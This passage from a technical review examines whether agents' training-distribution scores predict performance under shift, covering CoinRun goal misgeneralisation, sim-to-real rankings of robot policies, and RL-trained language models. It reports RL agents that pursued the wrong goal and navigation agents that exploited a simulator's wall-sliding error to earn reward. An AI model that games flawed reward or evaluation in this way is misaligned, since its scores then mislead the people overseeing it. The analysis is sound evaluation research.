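An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained rule that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance with so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. So even a return of 5.9 out of 10 may reflect no tendency to seek the coin. (They scored the test differently from the original experiment, so the percentages of the two are not comparable.)

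A little variety in the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level.

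The amount of variety needed depends on the game. In Keys and Chests, another of the original environments, each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it didn't need, before opening the last chest. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar game and found that ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels had plentiful keys and few chests. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, separating the cheese from the dish in 1% of levels was enough.

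### Six agents with equal training returns

Suppose six CoinRun agents each get the coin in 95% of training levels, so each has a true ID return of 9.5. Agents A, B and C seek the coin, while D, E and F only run to the right. A researcher measures their ID returns on 1,000 levels, then measures them again on 1,000 others.

| Agent | First ID score | Second ID score | OOD return |
|---|---|---|---|
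| A | 9.56 | 9.47 | 9.3 |
| B | 9.53 | 9.52 | 9.2 |
| C | 9.51 | 9.45 | 9.1 |
| D | 9.49 | 9.58 | 5.8 |
| E | 9.52 | 9.50 | 5.7 |
| F | 9.44 | 9.54 | 5.6 |

For the first set of scores, the squared rank differences add up to 6, so rho = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. For the second they add up to 52, and rho is −0.49. Both values are noise, because the standard error of each ID score is about 0.07, which is enough to produce all the differences in the table. Playing more levels would not help, because the six scores would only move closer to 9.5, and rho is undefined when all six are equal.

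A researcher who picks the agent with the highest ID score gets A (OOD return 9.3) the first time and D (OOD return 5.8) the second. In a population of 100 such agents, rho would be close to zero. The researcher could correctly conclude from this that ID return does not help in choosing an agent, but could not tell that half the agents seek the coin and half do not. The robot finger's reaching policies also scored near the maximum, but the remaining differences between them were not all noise.

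Adding weaker agents would produce a misleading correlation. Suppose four agents only run to the right and reach the end in 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% of levels. If each agent's chance of touching a moved coin is 0.6 times its chance of reaching the end, their OOD returns are 5.7, 4.8, 3.6 and 2.4. Rho is 1 because agents that survive longer run into more coins, even though none of the four seeks the coin.

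### Lost skill or another goal

Low OOD return has at least two possible causes. The agent may have lost its skill in the new environment, or it may be using that skill for something else. Recording how each level ends can separate them, as with these two invented agents:

| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | OOD return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 56% | 39% | 5% | 5.6 |
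| H | 56% | 1% | 43% | 5.6 |

Agent G gets through almost every level but runs past many coins, so it needs training levels with the coin in different places. Agent H needs more practice with obstacles. Their OOD returns are equal, so return alone doesn't indicate which remedy to try.

Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in the training environments, and missed coins in the test levels. Counting both kinds of failure in the test levels would also detect an agent that plays less skillfully when the coin is moved.

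It is also useful to measure how many coins an agent would collect without seeing them. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the original agent's return was nearly identical. This is a better control than an untrained rule, because the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles is the same in both tests. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

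An agent that reliably reaches the end of the level may have any of several goals. It could be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right.

They also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes:

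p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) · η(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and assumes that the agent acts to earn R. The second runs over fixed rules d that choose actions without any goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. If return is low but the goal-directed explanation fits the path better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old position and 0.07 for an agent that moved at random until it found a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, where counting outcomes is more practical.

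A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one with no skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed competently and was penalised repeatedly, so its return fell far below that of random actions. Among agents that all follow such a partner, the most skilful could have the lowest OOD return, which would make the correlation with ID return negative. In CoinRun, by contrast, skill at running right raises OOD return. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on whether the test rewards or penalises pursuit of the wrong goal.

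It is not always clear, however, whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks a skill. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained two controllers that decided when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. One controller used the game's images and called the expert in 11.4% of cases when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the agent's internal features and called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than absent (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin. If so, the agent can run and jump but has not learned to recognise coins. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could quickly learn the intended task in the new environment. Whether this agent could do so depends on how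 easily it could learn to recognise a coin.

### Training data that allow several goals

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on new data from the training distribution. They found that models for image recognition, medical imaging and language processing could behave very differently when the distribution shifted, even if the models differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

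They distinguish this from a conflict between ID and OOD performance. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, the best classifier on those photographs has to use the ink, and it will do worse on photographs without ink. CoinRun involves no such conflict, because an agent earns full training return whether it seeks the coin or runs right.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can accept an agent that pursues the wrong goal if too few levels distinguish that goal from the right one. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average training return. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best possible return can therefore accept this agent when α is no larger than ε.

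The same reasoning shows why ID return is a weak test. Suppose 1% of training levels have a moved coin, and an agent that runs right misses 40% of those coins. If it otherwise matches a coin-seeking agent that succeeds in 95% of levels, its ID return is only 0.04 points lower on a 10-point scale. Each agent would need to play about 24,000 training levels before that difference reached twice its standard error. On levels with moved coins, the difference is 4 points, and about ten levels per agent would be enough.

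Training can also concentrate on the informative levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that repeatedly select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In a maze where cheese usually lay in one corner, agents trained with these methods learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were informative, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The methods did less well in Keys and Chests when they had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts.

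### A thousand agents that differ by seed

CoinRun agents ran to the right regardless of their random seed, so the algorithm seems to favour that solution even though the training levels allow others. OOD returns vary little across such agents, which leaves little for a correlation to explain. In a simple maze, by contrast, changing only the seed changed the goal that agents pursued.

The maze comes from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it appeared to follow colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that this test was flawed because shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear in about half of the levels and the gem in only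 about a fifth. They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and trained over 1,000 agents, typically in batches of 100 that differed only in seed.

They measured skill as the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured the agent's goal as the share of levels in which it reached a particular object first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

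Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents went for it and others went for the gem, and most kept their skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this split to how images store colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and the seed determines which it uses. In a version with a plain black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. One shifted test therefore predicted another fairly well, as it did for the robot finger.

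Some behaviour was much rarer. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If that rate is typical, a researcher would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one like it, and would almost certainly see none in the usual handful of training runs.

An agent's training history also affects the goal it pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach either one object or, in two successive stages, two different objects. They then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects and fitted a score to every object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, so the agents' choices were largely consistent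 even though training had never rewarded a choice between these objects. Agents trained in two stages were still attracted to features of the first object after the second stage.

In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of the original result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so they could not directly measure how much the random seed affected an agent's preferences.

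## From simulator to real robot: does the ranking survive?

Apart from the finger policies that ran on hardware, the agents discussed so far were tested in shifted environments that were themselves software. A real robot is a harder test because it differs from its simulator in many ways at once, and nobody can list them all. Here the simulator is the benchmark and reality is the shifted environment. By 2026, the rankings of robot policies in several simulators almost exactly matched their rankings on real robots, with rank correlations of up to 0.98. But these comparisons used few policies of very unequal skill, and most of the policies had learned by imitation (copying recorded demonstrations) rather than by reinforcement learning. The difference matters because an agent that trains in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

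### Navigation agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether the results of a simulated navigation contest would hold on a real robot. They used reinforcement learning to train nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Each agent received camera input and the direction and distance to its goal, and had to stop within 20 cm of the goal. The agents differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings they trained with.

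The researchers then scanned a laboratory room in 3D, built a replica of it in Habitat, and sent every agent along the same routes in both. Each agent made 45 runs on the real robot, which took about 40 hours in total. Their sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is Pearson's r between the agents' simulated and real scores. They computed it for success rate and SPL, which gives a successful run less credit the longer its path is relative to the shortest possible path.

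Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public contest, SRCC was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. The value for success was low partly because of range restriction. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the way Habitat handled collisions. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something, but an agent in Habitat slid along any wall it hit, and the agents learned to use this to get around corners. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line from start to end, so a path could appear to cut through a wall and be shorter than the shortest possible route.

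They next searched for the simulator settings with the highest SRCC. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random motor noise. The best of the 22 combinations had no sliding and no noise. The contest already used no noise, so its settings differed from the best ones only in allowing sliding.

| | Sliding on (contest) | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
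| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in reversed order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Kendall's tau for SPL, from those pairs | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The agent with the highest SPL on the robot also had the highest SPL in the simulator under both settings. Anyone choosing a single agent by simulator SPL would therefore have chosen the best one on the robot even before the change, although the rest of the ranking was unreliable.

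### Visual encoders on three robots

A simulated ranking can also fail because the simulated tasks differ from the real ones. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five pretrained encoders for camera images. In four tasks (pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer), the policies learned by imitation. The researchers trained the policies for the robots on real demonstrations and those for the simulator on simulated demonstrations. Each comparison between simulator and robot therefore involves two separately trained policies that share an encoder. Like the traffic-signal study, it tests whether a ranking holds after retraining rather than whether a trained policy still works after a shift.

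Scores on CortexBench, a standard simulated suite, correlated with the real-robot results at −0.475. The researchers then built simulations that matched their own robots and camera positions. They used as many demonstrations as in the real experiments and tested each policy's final version instead of the one with the best validation score. The correlation rose to 0.895.

Both values pool results across encoders and tasks, so they also depend on which tasks are hard. Within each of the four tasks, the published success rates for the matched simulator give Pearson correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, all lower than the pooled 0.895. Someone choosing one encoder for all four tasks would average each encoder's success rates over the tasks first. Spearman's rho between average simulated and average real success is then 0.5, compared with −0.1 when the suite's overall score is used in place of average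 success in the matched simulator. Matching the simulator improved the ranking in both calculations, but with five encoders neither value is precise.

In a fifth task, a robot had to find the place shown in a photograph. The policies were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and then ran unchanged in a real apartment, so this task does test the ranking under a shift. Rho over the five encoders was 0.67. Three encoders had success rates between 60% and 61% in simulation, but 50%, 60% and 90% on the robot. The one that reached 90% had ranked third in simulation. Each real success rate comes from only ten episodes.

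Silwal and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained imitation policies on the real robots. The success rate in reaching and bottle-picking was 0% with all five encoders, so there was no real-robot ranking to compare with the simulator's.

### Weighing mistakes by their cost

Rho treats every swap of two neighbours alike, although confusing two nearly equal policies costs a user little and confusing a good one with a bad one costs a lot. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the cost into account. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adopts it from SIMPLER, an earlier simulated benchmark. For policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

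violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator and the robot order i and j differently, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

For each of the N policies, the formula takes the largest ranking error involving that policy, then averages these errors over all N policies. An MMRV of 0 means that the policies rank in the same order in the simulator as on the real robot.

Suppose two simulators score the same four policies.

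| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.05. This is the worst violation for both A and B, and C and D have none, so MMRV = (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.025. Simulator 2 swaps C and D, which differ by 0.30, so its MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.30 + 0.30)/4 = 0.15. Rho is 0.8 for both simulators because each swaps one adjacent pair.

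Pearson's r does distinguish them (0.97 and 0.58), but the recipe paper notes that r can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, so the paper reports all three measures.

A simulator can have the better MMRV and still pick the wrong policy. Simulator 1 has a better MMRV than simulator 2 but would lead a user to choose B, while simulator 2 correctly puts A first. MMRV also shrinks when the policies' real success rates are close. If four policies have real success rates of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 and a simulator reverses their order, rho is −1, but MMRV is only 0.025, the same as for simulator 1. A low MMRV can therefore mean either that the simulator ranks well or that the policies hardly differ.

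### Correlations above 0.9

By 2026, most of these comparisons used vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, output robot movements, and learn mainly by imitating demonstrations that people recorded on real robots. The real robot is therefore close to their training conditions, and the simulator is unfamiliar. Swapping which environment is familiar doesn't change the correlation, but it changes what a low simulated score means. The model may work well on a real robot and fail in the simulator only because it has never seen simulated images.

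Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, built over 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested existing policies in them without further training. They took most of the real results from RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on the same type of robot arm. For picking up objects, success in simulation correlated positively with results from 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing drawers, doors and similar fixtures were also positive but less certain, because they had fewer real episodes.

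*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video. The network starts from the first camera images of a real RoboArena episode. The policy chooses an action, the network generates the next images, and this repeats for 30 seconds. A language model that can interpret images then scores the video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Evaluating eight policies took about 100 hours on a single high-end processor.

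*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automatically built simulated copies of real scenes, each from a single video. It compared five policies on four tasks and three policies on three harder tasks.

| Simulator | Real comparison | Pearson's r | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces | Picking, 752 real tasks | 0.96 | rho = 0.98 |
| RoboWorld | RoboArena leaderboard, 8 policies | 0.989 | rho = 0.970 |
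| SimFoundry | 7 tasks, 3 to 5 policies each | 0.911 on average | MMRV = 0.018 on average |

Partial credit raised two of these correlations. When Jeon and colleagues scored each video only as a success or a failure, rho fell from 0.970 to 0.922. When Ranawaka and colleagues scored the separate steps of each task, the average r rose from 0.90 to 0.95. A score that records how far a policy got contains more information per episode than a yes or no, so it should reduce noise and ties. In RoboWorld, partial credit also helps when the generated video goes wrong. If an object vanishes after the robot has picked it up, the policy still gets credit for picking it up.

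### Few policies of very unequal skill

The correlations in the table are high partly because the policies differ so much. With a Pearson correlation of 0.989, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.86 for a group of policies with a quarter of the spread in simulated scores, and 0.56 for a group with a tenth. RoboWorld could therefore be unreliable for choosing between two versions of the same policy.

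Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft interior, a mine tunnel and a disaster site, then ran the same policies in generated videos of those places. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, although no robot on that leaderboard had worked in a spacecraft or a mine. The researchers take this as a sign that RoboWorld could evaluate policies for dangerous places. It could equally mean that the eight policies differ so much in ability that almost any reasonable test would rank them the same way. Deciding between these explanations would require real results from such places.

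These correlations are also uncertain because they are computed over few policies. For RoboWorld's rho of 0.970 over eight policies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to almost 1. With three policies, as on the harder SimFoundry tasks, a Pearson correlation above 0.9 would occur about one time in seven even if the simulated and real scores were unrelated. SimFoundry's average correlation over seven tasks is therefore better evidence than its result on any one of them.

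When policies have similar skill, small choices in the simulated test can determine which one scores higher. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5, a newer vision-language-action model, picked up objects 14 percentage points more often than its predecessor π0 with some wordings of the instruction. With wordings that were common in the training data, the two models were within 1 point of each other.

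Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, found an even larger effect of starting positions. On a simulated object-picking benchmark, π0.5 and another model, X-VLA, both succeeded from about 98% of the standard starting positions. The researchers then moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the placements where a third model usually succeeded. On these, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA 22.1%. This 67-point difference did not show up in the standard test because the objects were placed very close to where they had been in the training demonstrations.

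Ide and colleagues checked whether the harder test, with moved placements, predicts real-robot rankings better than the standard test does. They used SimplerEnv, a simulator for which real-robot rankings are available, and found that both scores had the same Kendall's tau with those rankings. The moved placements revealed a weakness that the standard score did not show, but there is no evidence yet that they are a better basis for choosing a model for a real robot.

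### Adapting policies to the simulator

The recipe paper looked for ways to raise the correlation. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, on a real robot arm and in three simulators. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the instruction's wording, or the object to be handled. The table gives averages over the types of change that each simulator supports.

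| Simulator | Average rho | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the models | 0.875 | 0.015 |

The correlation varies widely between tests, which the averages don't show. In VLA-Arena, the simulator's ranking of the five models matched the real-robot ranking exactly when instructions were reworded (rho = 1), but the two were uncorrelated when appearance changed (rho = 0).

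The first of the recipe's three parts is to choose a simulator in which the most harmful changes are the same as on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt the models' performance most, followed by moved objects. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena moved objects did the most harm. The simulators that better matched the real pattern of failures also ranked the models more accurately, but only three simulators were compared.

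The second part is to ensure that each change tests what it is meant to. REALM's original layout test moved only the surrounding objects, so a model could succeed by repeating a memorised movement. The researchers changed the test to move the object the robot had to handle.

The third part is to train each model briefly on demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. This is meant to make simulated images less unfamiliar to the models, not to raise their scores, and some models scored lower on some tasks afterward. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated ranking of the models was still fairly accurate, but the simulator was worse than before any fine-tuning at showing which changes do the most harm. The researchers think the models had overfitted to the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction.

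Fine-tuning removes a real source of error, but the simulator then scores an adapted version of each model, so a model can move up the ranking just because it adapts easily. The improvement from 0.700 to 0.875 is also based on five models. Ten demonstrations was the best of three amounts that the researchers compared with the same real results, so the gain could be smaller for models that weren't used to choose that amount.

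### Does a tuned simulator predict new policies?

Adjusting a simulator until it agrees with reality is a form of training, with the simulator's settings as the parameters and the tested policies as the data. Agreement on those policies therefore overstates how well the simulator would predict new ones, just as an agent's return on its training levels overstates how well it would do on new levels. Even if the simulator's results under 22 independent settings were unrelated to reality, the best setting would be expected to show a correlation of about 0.65 over nine agents. The 22 settings in the Habitat search were far from independent, so the inflation there is smaller but not zero.

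A change to the simulator is more likely to work for other policies if there is a physical reason for it. Turning off sliding makes physical sense because the real robot stops when it hits something. Real motors are noisy, so there is no such reason to remove the motor noise, though Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the noise may not have matched the real robot. The tuned simulator agreed best with reality when the noise was removed, but testing without noise cannot reveal whether a new agent fails when its motors are imprecise.

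The simplest check is to tune the simulator on some policies and measure the agreement on others. The published SPL scores allow a very small version of this. Six of the nine agents had trained with sliding off and three with sliding on. For the first six, rho between simulated and real SPL rises from 0.71 with the contest settings to 0.93 with sliding off, so a researcher with only those six would have turned sliding off. For the other three, that choice raises rho from −0.87 to 0.5, which is encouraging, but three agents are far too few to be conclusive.

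The same scores raise doubt about whether the result holds in other places. Kadian and colleagues also tested the agents in Gibson, a collection of scanned homes, offices and other buildings, with sliding on and off. The table gives rho between each simulated SPL and the real SPL in the laboratory room.

| Simulated place | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the laboratory | 0.70 | 0.90 |
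| Gibson buildings | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Turning off sliding improved the agreement in the replica but nearly eliminated it in Gibson. The three agents trained with sliding account for much of this. When sliding was turned off, their SPL in Gibson fell by more than 40%, from 0.56–0.66 to 0.32–0.36, although they scored 0.58–0.64 on the real robot in the laboratory. The low Gibson scores may be accurate, because a habit learned with sliding could do more harm in larger, more cluttered buildings than in one room with cardboard obstacles, but no robot ran in those buildings to test this. The SRCC of 0.875 is evidence about one room, and a user with a different building would need to measure it again there.

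Agreement can also fall sharply when other researchers repeat a test under their own conditions. PolaRiS, an earlier simulator built from videos of real scenes, had shown strong agreement with real robots. When Ranawaka and colleagues, who built the competing simulator SimFoundry, ran their policies in PolaRiS, its average Pearson correlation was below about 0.32, compared with 0.911 for SimFoundry. They had left out the brief fine-tuning on simulated data that improves PolaRiS's results. Their comparison needs some caution because they were testing a competitor, but it suggests that the agreement depended on the fine-tuning as well as on the simulator.

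People who tune a benchmark can adjust many settings besides the physics. Vision-language-action models predict several actions at a time, and the evaluator decides how many the robot carries out before the model receives a new observation. Ide and colleagues found that raising this number from 5 to 30 increased X-VLA's success rate with one robot arm in SimplerEnv from 0% to 94%. An evaluator who picks such settings after seeing the real-robot results can raise the correlation between simulated and real performance without improving the simulator.

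Agents trained by reinforcement learning inside the tuned simulator are the hardest case. The Habitat agents found the sliding error because exploiting it earned them reward. Models trained on real demonstrations were not rewarded for exploiting simulator errors, so a simulator can rank them correctly and still contain errors that a new agent would exploit. The high correlations of 2026 therefore support using these simulators to compare imitation-trained models, but they are weak evidence that the simulators would correctly rank agents trained inside them. To test this, researchers would have to train new agents in the tuned simulator, run them on the robot, and compute the correlation again.

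## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a complete response is an episode. For mathematics problems, a program usually checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is the share of problems the model answers correctly, so accuracy takes the place of return. For models that act as agents, calling software tools over many steps, the success rate takes its place.

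Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers or worked solutions.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on familiar problems while lowering it on unfamiliar ones. But this evidence comes from comparing a few closely related models, and studies of more models mostly haven't measured the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

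### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model gains from seeing the test in advance. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy, the "oracle", on the test problems themselves. They then scored both on the test problems and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

OPG = (A_oracle − A_train) / A_oracle

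where A_oracle and A_train are the two accuracies. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler are sets of mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training problems | RL on test problems | OPG for RL | OPG for SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.6% |
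| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% | 32.0% |

With reinforcement learning, the gap stayed below 2% for a 3B model, a Llama model, another algorithm and three other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues infer that testing on unseen problems is no longer enough to measure generalisation, and that these benchmarks cannot reliably distinguish further progress.

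Some of the small gaps were almost guaranteed. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning on the test problems raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, so the gap could not exceed 3.8% unless ordinary training made the model worse. The HeadQA result is more informative because training on the test problems raised accuracy by 23.4 points, and ordinary training achieved all but 0.4 points of that gain.

The contrast with SFT is also weaker than it looks, because SFT on the training problems made the models less accurate on all four benchmarks, at both sizes. On MATH, even the 7B model trained by SFT on the test problems scored 64.2%, below the untuned model's 68.8%. The large SFT gaps therefore mostly reflect differences in how much accuracy the models lost in training.

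Successful generalisation within a distribution would also produce a gap near zero, since the training and test problems come from the same source. A benchmark with such a gap may still be able to rank models. After reinforcement learning on the training problems, the 7B model beat the 3B model by 5 to 9 points on every benchmark.

Another possible explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5's pretraining on web text leaves it open to contamination on popular mathematics benchmarks, which makes conclusions from those benchmarks unreliable. If a model has memorised a test, training on it again may add little. The small gaps for Llama and on medical questions suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. The paper's published version, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), used newly generated arithmetic problems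 to rule out leakage, and only accurate rewards produced steady gains on those problems.

### Harder, more distant and counterfactual problems

Chen and colleagues also ran three stress tests. In the first, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The five 7B models had almost the same average accuracy over all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on level 5 scored 64.0%, while the one trained on level 1 scored 52.0%. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy by level, because the average hides such differences.

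But the level-5 model had trained on those hardest problems. On new problems of the same level, the two models scored 52.5% and 50.0%, a difference of one problem in 40. The 3B models differed more on new problems (47.5% against 32.5%), which is better evidence that training on hard problems helps.

The second test measured how accuracy changes as problems become less like the training data. Chen and colleagues converted 44,785 problems into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and trained a specialist model on 2,000 problems from one small region. They divided the remaining problems into five groups by distance from that region. The table shows the specialist's accuracy minus that of the untuned model.

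| Distance from the training problems | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Training helped on nearby problems and apparently hurt on distant ones. Each group had 80 test problems, so the losses in the last row amount to three problems at one model size and two at the other. If the specialist and the untuned model get different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. The steady decline with distance at both sizes is stronger evidence than either negative value, although both sizes were tested on the same problems.

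The third test replaced a familiar rule with a false one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule. The 3B model fell from 64.2% on ordinary problems to 36.0%, and the 7B model from 74.8% to 41.2%. Each lost about 45% of its accuracy, and the 7B model stayed ahead. Chen and colleagues describe a model that ignored the stated rule and used the standard order of operations. But they tested only models that had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the weakness may have existed before that training.

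### From a reversal to a correlation

The distance test compares two models at a time, an untuned model and the specialist trained from it. With two models, rho can only be 1 or −1, so any reversal in their order gives −1. In a larger population, the effect of such reversals on rho depends on the other models in the population.

Suppose that both 7B models beat both 3B models at every distance.

| Model | Rank on nearest problems | Rank on farthest problems |
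|---|---|---|
| 7B specialist | 1 | 2 |
| 7B untuned | 2 | 1 |
| 3B specialist | 3 | 4 |
| 3B untuned | 4 | 3 |

Rho over the four models is 0.6, although training reversed the order within each pair. With five sizes instead of two, rho would be 0.94. The correlation over many models can therefore be high even if training made every one of them worse on distant problems. The ranking is reliable for choosing a model size, but not for deciding whether to train the model on nearby problems.

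The difficulty test has five models of each size, which is still too few. Across the 7B models, rho between accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels is −0.5 on the problems used for training and 0.73 on the new problems. The value of 0.73 depends heavily on one model that missed one more easy problem than the others.

### Agent leaderboards

Leaderboards for language-model agents provide larger populations. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose judging them by "predictive validity", the correlation between agents' ranks on the leaderboard's own tasks and their ranks on other tasks. They describe three tests for a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment:

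- new scenarios drawn from the same mix as before;
- a type of equipment left out of the original ranking, such as hydraulic pumps after ranking on chillers;
- the same requests with different wording, renamed machines, shifted dates or irrelevant details.

The first of the three tests is still an in-distribution test, and the researchers have not yet run any of them. The evidence so far comes from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, analysed in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Teams could see their public scores while they worked, and the organisers then tested each team's best entry on hidden scenarios with unfamiliar equipment.

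| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| rho | 0.69 | −0.13 |

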